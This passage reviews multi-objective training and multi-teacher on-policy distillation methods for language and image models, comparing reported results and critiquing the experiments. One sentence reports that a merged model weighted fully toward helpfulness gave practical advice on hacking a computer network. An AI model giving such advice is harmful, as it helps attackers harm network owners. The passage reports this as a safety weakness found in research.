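Reinforcement learning can also be unstable with a single reward. When trained on accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base fell 5.9 points from its peak, averaged over three seeds. The equally weighted joint run fell 14.1 points and ended at 35.9%, so most of its drop came from adding the other rewards. The conciseness reward, whose target kept shrinking, may have caused part of the drop.

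Their own method, COVER, uses the covariance law, under which a small update raises an objective if its reward varies together with the score being trained. COVER tracks a running average $\bar c_m$ of objective $m$'s covariance with the strength of the update on each output. When the average is below a target $c^*_m$, it raises the objective's weight:

$$\lambda_m\leftarrow\lambda_m\,e^{\eta_\lambda\max(0,\;c^*_m-\bar c_m)}$$

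The multiplier never drops below 1, so an objective can lose influence only when the others gain weight. COVER can act before the covariance turns negative if the target is above zero.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 with fixed weights to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. These results are for the best of four targets, as judged on the test set. With the lowest target, 0.15, accuracy fell by 0.165, slightly more than with fixed weights.

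The best target was 0.40, well above the usual covariances in training, between 0.05 and 0.16. The average never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until accuracy made up 74% of the total weight. Comparing COVER with a fixed weighting that puts a similar emphasis on accuracy would show how much of the benefit comes from the controller.

COVER also helped on the coding test MBPP, where the pass rate fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141, but it again reduced conciseness. It did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage, which happened too quickly for the weights to adjust.

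### Training on hypervolume

Hypervolume multiplies gains instead of adding them, so it can rank balanced outputs higher than a weighted sum would. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) use such a product as the reward in GRPO in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*. For each quality, they subtract the lowest score in the group from the summary's score and add 0.1, then multiply the results across qualities.

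If A, B and J were the three outputs in a group, the worst score on each objective would be 0.45. A and B would each get 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055, and J would get 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so J would score highest. Without the added 0.1, A and B would get zero, however good they were on their stronger objective.

On news articles, this reward raised the average of four quality scores to 0.943, compared with 0.922 for GRPO on an equally weighted sum. Coherence, consistency and fluency were higher, but relevance fell from 0.954 to 0.934. On summaries of US legislation, relevance was equal and the other three scores were higher. UniEval supplied the rewards and also did the scoring, so the gains need confirming with an independent test.

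Lu and colleagues use hypervolume in a second method, which rewards progress by the model as a whole. After each step, they score the model on a validation set and calculate how much hypervolume it adds to the best checkpoints so far. Every reward in the next batch is multiplied by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$$

where tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The factor is 0.5 when the new model adds nothing and can't exceed 2. The team added the floor of 0.5 because rewards of zero led to longer and worse answers, probably because another term in the training objective, which concerns the randomness of the outputs, then dominated the updates.

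The same factor applies to every output and every objective, so it can't change the balance between objectives. In standard GRPO it has no effect at all, because doubling all the rewards in a group doubles both their differences from the mean and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The differences reported for GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 with the accuracy-focused weights, are therefore probably variation between runs.

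With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the factor can change the size of each step. In these experiments, the method improved all three objectives under two of the three weightings but lowered accuracy and clarity under equal weights. The team ran each REINFORCE configuration three times and reported the run that converged fastest, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

Another way to use hypervolume is to reward each output for its exclusive contribution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IB-GRPO*, object that this signal can vanish. They train a language model to recommend sequences of exercises to students, and many candidate sequences are so alike that each adds almost no volume of its own. Their alternative compares outputs in pairs with the additive epsilon indicator:

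$$R_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\max_m\,(r_{i,m}-r_{j,m})\Big)$$

If output $j$ is strictly better than output $i$ on every objective, the maximum is negative and output $i$ takes a large penalty. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharply the penalty grows.

The objection is only partly right. GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences within a group, so tiny contributions can still produce full-sized advantages. The problem is that every dominated output contributes exactly zero, however far it falls short of the front, and normalization can't recover the differences between these outputs. The pairwise formula can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues give Song and colleagues' method as an example of the weakness, but that method multiplies each output's own margins, so a dominated output still gets a positive reward.

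Guevara, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, have a different aim. They want a single model whose outputs cover many trade-offs between them, which is useful in drug design, where chemists may not know the best compromise until they have tested several molecules. Their objective is the expected hypervolume of $n$ outputs sampled from the model. They show that the right reward for an output $x$, given the current model $p$, is

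$$f(x)=n\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p^{\,n-1}}\big[\mathrm{HV}(S\cup\{x\})-\mathrm{HV}(S)\big]$$

This is proportional to the volume that $x$ adds, on average, to $n-1$ other outputs from the same model. The reward changes as the model changes, so the method recalculates it in each round. It also uses KL penalties to keep the model close to both its previous version and the original.

Suppose $n$ is 2, the reference point is (0, 0), and the model always produces outputs that score like A. A second output like A adds nothing to the hypervolume, one like J adds 0.09, and one like B adds 0.2025. Training would therefore push the model towards producing both A and B. If it produces each half the time, the expected hypervolume of two outputs is 0.506, compared with 0.36 for a model that always produces J. On peptide and molecule design, Guevara and colleagues report that their method achieves a higher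 expected hypervolume than existing ones. But a chatbot user who sees only one answer would probably prefer J.

### The price on each specialist's reward

Image generators trained on several rewards have come close to specialists, which are trained on only one. *PromptRL* (2026) trains a language model to rewrite prompts alongside the image generator. Its specialists, each scored on the reward it was trained on, reached 0.97 on GenEval, 0.98 on text rendering and 24.05 on PickScore. One model trained on all three rewards scored 0.93, 0.96 and 23.94.

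Zheng and colleagues' joint DiffusionNFT model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering, while the specialists for those tasks scored 0.98 and 0.97. Training started from the base model without guidance, and relative to that baseline the joint model kept about 95% of the GenEval specialist's gain and 93% of the text-rendering specialist's. Compared with the GenEval specialist, the joint model scored 0.04 lower on GenEval but 0.55 higher on text rendering.

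Other image models trained on several rewards lost between 0.01 (Wang and Pang's model with a quality floor) and 0.09 (the APEX model) on text rendering.

The losses were larger in the language-model experiments. In Lu and Jiang's experiment, joint training with equal weights led to accuracy about 18 points lower than training on accuracy alone. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the gated model kept 57% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy, 56% in reasoning correctness and 31% in efficiency, but only 3% in verification. Verification was one of four grades averaged into one of three rewards, so it had a twelfth of the total weight. A larger weight might have kept more of that gain but reduced the others.

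The prompts may partly explain why the results differ between images and maths. A text-rendering reward matters only for prompts that ask for words in the image, so different rewards can train the model on different prompts. In the maths experiments, every reward applied to every answer, and the easiest way to shorten an answer was often to leave out work that helped make it correct.

Adding another reward can also worsen results on an existing one. Liu and colleagues trained a coding model with GDPO on the share of tests passed and a gated length reward, then repeated the training with a third reward for code that runs without errors. On the Codeforces problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 5.6% to 1.8%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 71.2% to 69.4%. On the other three benchmarks, the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

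### The cost in compute

A joint run replaces several specialist runs. Jang and colleagues trained candidate specialists on seven rewards for 300 steps each, or 2,100 steps in all. Each joint run also took 300 steps, but they made four to compare weights and gates, for a total of 1,200. Every output in a joint run also needs a score on every reward, which adds computation when a large judge model supplies some of the scores.

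Methods that compute a separate gradient for each objective are slower. Lu and colleagues report that their gradient-based weighting took an average of 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for their hypervolume factor, even though they computed the gradients only for the middle layers to save time. COVER needs no separate gradients and adds almost no computation to a run, but its target has to be tuned, and each new target takes another run.

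## Training specialists first and combining them

The abilities a specialist loses in training matter less if the developer never intends to release it on its own. Training one model per reward also prevents an easy reward from crowding out a difficult one, and lets each run have its own prompts, algorithm and settings. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams can work in parallel, and that a failed run means restarting one specialist instead of the whole project. Once the specialists are trained, the developer can route each request to one of them, average their weights, or train a new model to imitate them.

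### Routing requests between specialists

Routing keeps every specialist and sends each request to one of them. Choosing between A and B at random averages 0.675 on each objective, compared with 0.60 for the joint model J. Routing by need can do better. If half the users care only about the first objective and half only about the second, sending each user's requests to the specialist for their objective gives everyone 0.90 on the one they care about.

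These averages don't help when each answer must meet both standards. Suppose an answer needs at least 0.5 on both objectives to be usable, and every answer scores close to its model's average. Then all of J's answers are usable, and none of A's or B's are.

Specialist image generators can do well on their own tasks but be poorly suited to a request that combines two of them. In *DiffusionOPD*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, one on text rendering, and one for appearance, using an equal mix of PickScore, ClipScore and HPSv2.1. Sending each kind of test prompt to the matching model would give 0.96 on GenEval, 0.93 on text rendering and 24.02 on PickScore, close to the best scores in their comparison. But neither the text-rendering model nor the appearance model suits a request for an attractive poster with correct wording. The text-rendering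 model scores only 5.26 on Aesthetic, compared with 6.22 for the appearance model, and the appearance model scores only 0.59 on text rendering.

Routing also means storing several models. The cost is small if, as here, each consists of LoRA weights added to a shared model.

### Averaging the weights

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine specialists into one model without further training. It averages the parameters of specialists trained from the same base model:

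$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Changing the coefficients $\lambda_i$ produces models with different trade-offs.

Averaging the weights of specialists produces a model whose scores differ from the average of the specialists' scores. Jang and colleagues merged their four specialists with equal coefficients. The table compares the merged model's scores with the average of the four specialists' scores, which is the result expected from sending each prompt to a specialist chosen at random.

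| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7109 | 0.7551 | 0.6501 | 0.6429 | 0.7847 |
| Random routing between the four specialists | 0.7086 | 0.7737 | 0.6338 | 0.6619 | 0.8014 |
| Equal average of their weights | 0.7236 | 0.7843 | 0.6469 | 0.6830 | 0.8071 |

The merged model is better than random routing on all five objectives and needs memory for only one model. However, it keeps only 31% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy. One likely reason is that each specialist contributes only a quarter of the weight changes it learned.

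Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect with three specialists, for maths, instruction following and software engineering. A plain average of their weights kept 33% of the specialists' gains. Task arithmetic, which adds the specialists' weight changes using coefficients that need not sum to 1, kept 86%, ranging from 73% for maths to 100% for instruction following.

A fixed merge also uses the same coefficients for every prompt and every layer. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small gating network that reads the model's internal activations and sets the coefficients separately at each layer. The specialists stay frozen while an evolutionary algorithm varies a population of gating networks and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. The user assigns a weight to each objective, and the system selects the gating network that scores best under those weights.

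In experiments on three tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, this method had the best average weighted score among the methods that let users adjust the trade-off without retraining. Using one set of coefficients for all layers gave much worse results on the task where this was tested. The researchers also found that using a user's preference weights directly as merging coefficients can lose up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted score, so someone who values two objectives equally may need to merge the models in unequal proportions.

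The method is limited to what some combination of the frozen specialists can do. On a dialogue task, training a separate model for each set of weights gave a better weighted score. Adjustable trade-offs can also weaken safety. With all the weight on helpfulness, the system gave practical advice when asked about hacking a computer network.

Kong and colleagues also state a theorem that their selection rule never lowers the population's hypervolume on a given batch of prompts, but this isn't true in general. With the reference point at (0.35, 0.35), a population of A and B has a hypervolume of 0.10. If J becomes a candidate and only two can stay, the rule first picks J, which has the largest hypervolume on its own, and then picks A or B. The total falls to 0.0925. The error doesn't affect the measured results.

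### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. A simpler method is to fine-tune the student on answers written by the specialists. But the student is then trained only on the specialists' answers, so its training doesn't cover what to do after a mistake of its own.

On-policy distillation avoids this by using answers that the student writes. Ma and colleagues' version, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), starts the student as a copy of the base model and repeats four steps:

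1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The program chooses the teacher for the prompt's subject, such as the maths specialist for a maths problem.
3. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

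The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. Each token has its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same one. The updates reduce the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the student's own answers.

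Ma and colleagues compared this with other methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows each method's retained gain, which is the share of the matching specialist's improvement that the method achieved.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Joint training | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
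| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Plain average of the weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

MOPD has the highest average, but its lead over joint training is uncertain. Joint training scored higher on two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2025 and the instruction-following test IFEval. In software engineering, the gap between 95% and 84% comes from a difference of eight problems out of 500 (50.4% solved versus 48.8%) in a single evaluation of each model.

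Once the teachers existed, MOPD approached its best level after training on about 25,000 answers for instruction following and 30,000 for software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per subject. But training each teacher took another 150,000 to 175,000, so the complete process did not need fewer answers overall.

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Ma and colleagues trained a student that started with 54.5% accuracy on AIME 2026. The maths specialist raised its accuracy to 65.3%, but when they replaced the specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, accuracy fell to 51.6%. In another version of the training, which used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, it fell below 1%. The larger model's probabilities differed much more from the student's at the start, with a KL divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

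Teachers do not always have to start from the same model as the student. In *MOPD-Router* (2026), standard MOPD with teachers built on Qwen3-4B raised the average score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 27.1 to 36.3.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) finds that a student can fall well short of the specialists even when perfect subject labels match every prompt to the right teacher. One reason is that the training loss is summed over tokens, so subjects with long answers get a disproportionate share of the training.

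Some prompts also need several skills, such as a maths problem that requires code and a particular answer format. *MOPD-Router* therefore reweights all the teachers at every token. Its best rule uses a teacher only where the teacher's correction to the student points in the same direction as the changes the teacher learned in its own training. This rule ignores subject labels, but on prompts that have them it scored 3.95 points higher than standard MOPD.

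### Use in large models

Several developers have used this kind of distillation in large models, though not always to combine specialists. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained teachers for areas including coding, search, maths and safety, then distilled them into a model with 309 billion parameters. By default, the training combined the teacher's signal with ordinary rewards for the student's answers. The table compares the student with the best teacher on each of five tests.

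| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The technical report says MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in all domains, but the last two rows contradict this. The student kept only about a third of the BrowseComp teacher's gain and became worse at creative writing than before. Ma and colleagues also present results for this model, but leave out both tests.

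*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The developers used fine-tuning and then GRPO to train separate experts for areas such as maths, coding and instruction following, and then distilled the experts into one model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), they used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the entire vocabulary during training.

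*MOPD-Router* and Jang and colleagues also list GLM-5 as a user of MOPD, but MOPD trains its specialists independently, whereas GLM-5 was a single model trained in stages. According to *GLM-5* (2026), this staged training weakened skills from earlier stages, so the final stage used distillation, with checkpoints from those stages as teachers, to recover the lost skills.

A later example is *Micius-Flash* (2026), an engineering model released in November, which learned from four specialists.

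### Choosing a teacher by the first unmet requirement

Routing prompts to specialists by subject doesn't work when all the objectives apply to the same prompt. Every answer to a maths problem, for example, should be correct, well reasoned and concise. Jang and colleagues' method, Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation (LMOPD), instead selects the specialist that teaches based on what is wrong with each answer.

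The developer ranks the objectives by priority. With four specialists, the order was correctness, reasoning correctness, verification, efficiency, then conciseness, and the specialist for reasoning correctness also taught correctness. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers, and the program checks each one against the objectives in order. An answer fails on correctness, or on an objective graded by a judge, if it gets less than full marks. It fails on conciseness if it scores below the average of the eight. The first objective an answer fails determines which specialist corrects it. If it passes every check, no specialist corrects it.

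A wrong answer therefore always goes to the correctness teacher, however long it is. The rule also works when all eight answers are wrong, even though GRPO can learn nothing from a correctness reward in that case.

A specialist for a lower priority might still push the student away from something a higher-priority specialist teaches. LMOPD tries to prevent this by removing the opposing part of the correction. At each token position, specialist $m$'s correction is the list of differences

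$$\Delta_m(a)=\log\pi_m(a)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(a)$$

for every possible next token $a$, shifted so that their average under the student's probabilities is zero. Let $d$ be the chosen specialist's correction and $c$ that of a higher-priority specialist. If their inner product $\langle d,c\rangle$ is negative, the program replaces $d$ with

$$d-\frac{\langle d,c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

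Suppose the only possible next words are "check", "therefore" and "wait", and the student assigns them equal probability. The efficiency specialist's correction is (−2, +2, 0), and the correctness specialist's is (+1, 0, −1). Their inner product is −2, so the program adds the correctness correction to the efficiency correction, giving (−1, +2, −1), whose inner product with the correctness correction is zero. The new correction still raises "therefore", but lowers "check" by half as much.

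The method makes one pass through the higher-priority specialists, so removing a conflict with one specialist can bring back a conflict with an earlier one. It also gives rare and common tokens equal weight in the inner product. Jang and colleagues therefore present it as a heuristic, with no guarantee that scores on higher priorities won't fall.

### What LMOPD kept

The first experiment used two teachers. One specialized in reasoning quality, measured as the average of the judge's four grades, and taught both correctness and reasoning. The other specialized in conciseness. The table shows the retained gains.

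| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Random choice of teacher | 30.4% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Weight average, 2 to 1 for the reasoning specialist | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |

LMOPD did better than the other combined models on the first two objectives, but its result is very close to the reasoning specialist's. An answer went to the conciseness teacher only if it was correct and had full marks on all four reasoning grades, which the judge was told to give only to rare, exceptionally good answers. Only 0.6% of answers met this condition, so the student learned almost entirely from the reasoning specialist, which was already more concise than the base model. In three repeated runs, LMOPD kept 47% to 53% of the conciseness gain, so it probably added a little to that specialist's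 39%.

This also limits what we can conclude from the random-routing control. Random routing presumably sent about half the answers to the conciseness teacher, so the two runs differed greatly in how often each specialist taught, as well as in which answers it taught. Randomly reassigning the teachers among the answers, while keeping each teacher's share of answers the same, would separate these effects.

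The second experiment used four teachers.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning correctness | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| LMOPD without removing opposing corrections | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random choice of teacher | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Equal average of the weights | 31.4% | 51.6% | −2.3% | 28.7% | 40.2% |
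| Joint training with a correctness gate | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Reasoning-correctness specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 7.7% | −8.9% | 13.0% |

LMOPD kept far more of the gains on the two highest priorities than the other combined models, but scored slightly below the base model on verification and efficiency. Only 13.7% of answers went to the three lower-priority specialists. Jang and colleagues call this problem starvation and suggest reserving a minimum share of answers for each specialist.

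LMOPD matches the reasoning-correctness specialist on the first two priorities, within the evaluation error, but is behind it on the third, with a verification score of 0.6405 against 0.6609. The single specialist would therefore rank higher under the paper's own priority order. LMOPD is better only on the last two objectives.

Removing opposing corrections made little difference with two teachers, because there were almost none to remove. With four, it appears to have raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. That gain is suggestive, since it is larger than the standard deviation of 0.5 points across three repeated runs with two teachers, but each version with four teachers ran only once. All the experiments used a proprietary model and training data, so others can't repeat them exactly. They also used only maths problems, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

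### Mixing the teachers at every token

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also deals with objectives that share a prompt, but it averages the teachers' probabilities at every token instead of choosing between teachers. The student imitates that average while continuing joint training with GDPO and equal weights. The teachers aren't quite specialists, since each trained on both rewards with most of the weight on one.

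The first test involved calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. API-Bank is a separate test of tool use.

| Model | Accuracy reward (−3 to 3) | Correct format | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO with equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| Teacher with 90% of the weight on accuracy | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
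| Teacher with 90% of the weight on format | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

SMOPD and the format teacher both solved the format problem, and the format teacher equalled or beat SMOPD on both training rewards. A joint run with different weights would therefore have been enough for those two rewards. The argument for combining the teachers depends on API-Bank, where SMOPD scored higher than either teacher. With a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO on the summed rewards already produced the correct format 97.5% of the time and was slightly more accurate than SMOPD.

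The second test, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured helpfulness and harmlessness, is more favourable to SMOPD. The helpfulness teacher scored 5.15 on helpfulness and 5.85 on harmlessness, and the harmlessness teacher scored 4.87 and 6.18. SMOPD scored 5.12 and 6.18, so it nearly matched the first teacher on helpfulness and equalled the second on harmlessness. GDPO scored 4.99 and 6.01. The same reward models provided both the training signal and the test scores, so the result needs checking with an independent measure.

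Much of the improvement depended on the joint training. Distillation alone raised the average of the two scores from GDPO's 5.498 to 5.544, and adding joint training raised it to 5.639. Specialization can also fail. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each teacher scored below the GDPO model even on the quality it emphasized, though SMOPD still scored about the same as GDPO (5.590 against 5.583).

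### Image generators and the full cost

*DiffusionOPD* applies on-policy distillation to image generators. At each step of removing noise from an image, training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's. The three models described under routing act as teachers, each for its own kind of prompt. The table also shows two jointly trained models and one trained on the rewards in sequence, with elapsed training time in hours.

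| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | Aesthetic | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | – |
| GenEval teacher | 0.96 | 0.40 | 22.04 | 5.24 | 46.9 |
| Text-rendering teacher | 0.65 | 0.93 | 22.27 | 5.26 | 33.2 |
| Appearance teacher | 0.49 | 0.59 | 24.02 | 6.22 | 85.8 |
| Joint training with GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 0.94 | 23.12 | 5.61 | 129.9 |
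| Joint training with DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.96 | 22.59 | 5.41 | 128.4 |
| One reward after another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | about 148.5 |
| Distilled student | 0.96 | 0.94 | 23.99 | 6.15 | 11.3, plus the teachers |

The GenEval teacher did worse than the guided base model on all seven other measures in the full results, and the appearance teacher did worse than the base model on GenEval. The text-rendering teacher lost little outside its own task. The student avoided these losses and nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's task. It matched or beat both the sequentially trained model and the joint model trained with GRPO-Guard on all eight measures. The other joint model was slightly better than the student at text rendering but clearly worse on appearance.

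Separate training helped partly because the team could choose an algorithm for each reward. They used DiffusionNFT for GenEval, where it learned quickly, but not for text rendering, where it often raised the reward while badly damaging image quality.

Li and colleagues report a total training time of 85.8 + 11.3 hours, or about 97. This counts only the slowest teacher, which is reasonable if there is enough hardware to train all three at once. Adding up every run gives about 177 hours, compared with about 129 for joint training. If all the runs used the same number of processors, the better student took roughly 37% more computing time to train.

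Less training remains if the teachers already exist or only one of them needs replacing. Distillation took 11 hours here, and LMOPD needed 40 or 80 training steps after 300 for each specialist. A developer who later improves one reward can retrain the teacher for that reward and repeat the distillation without retraining the others.
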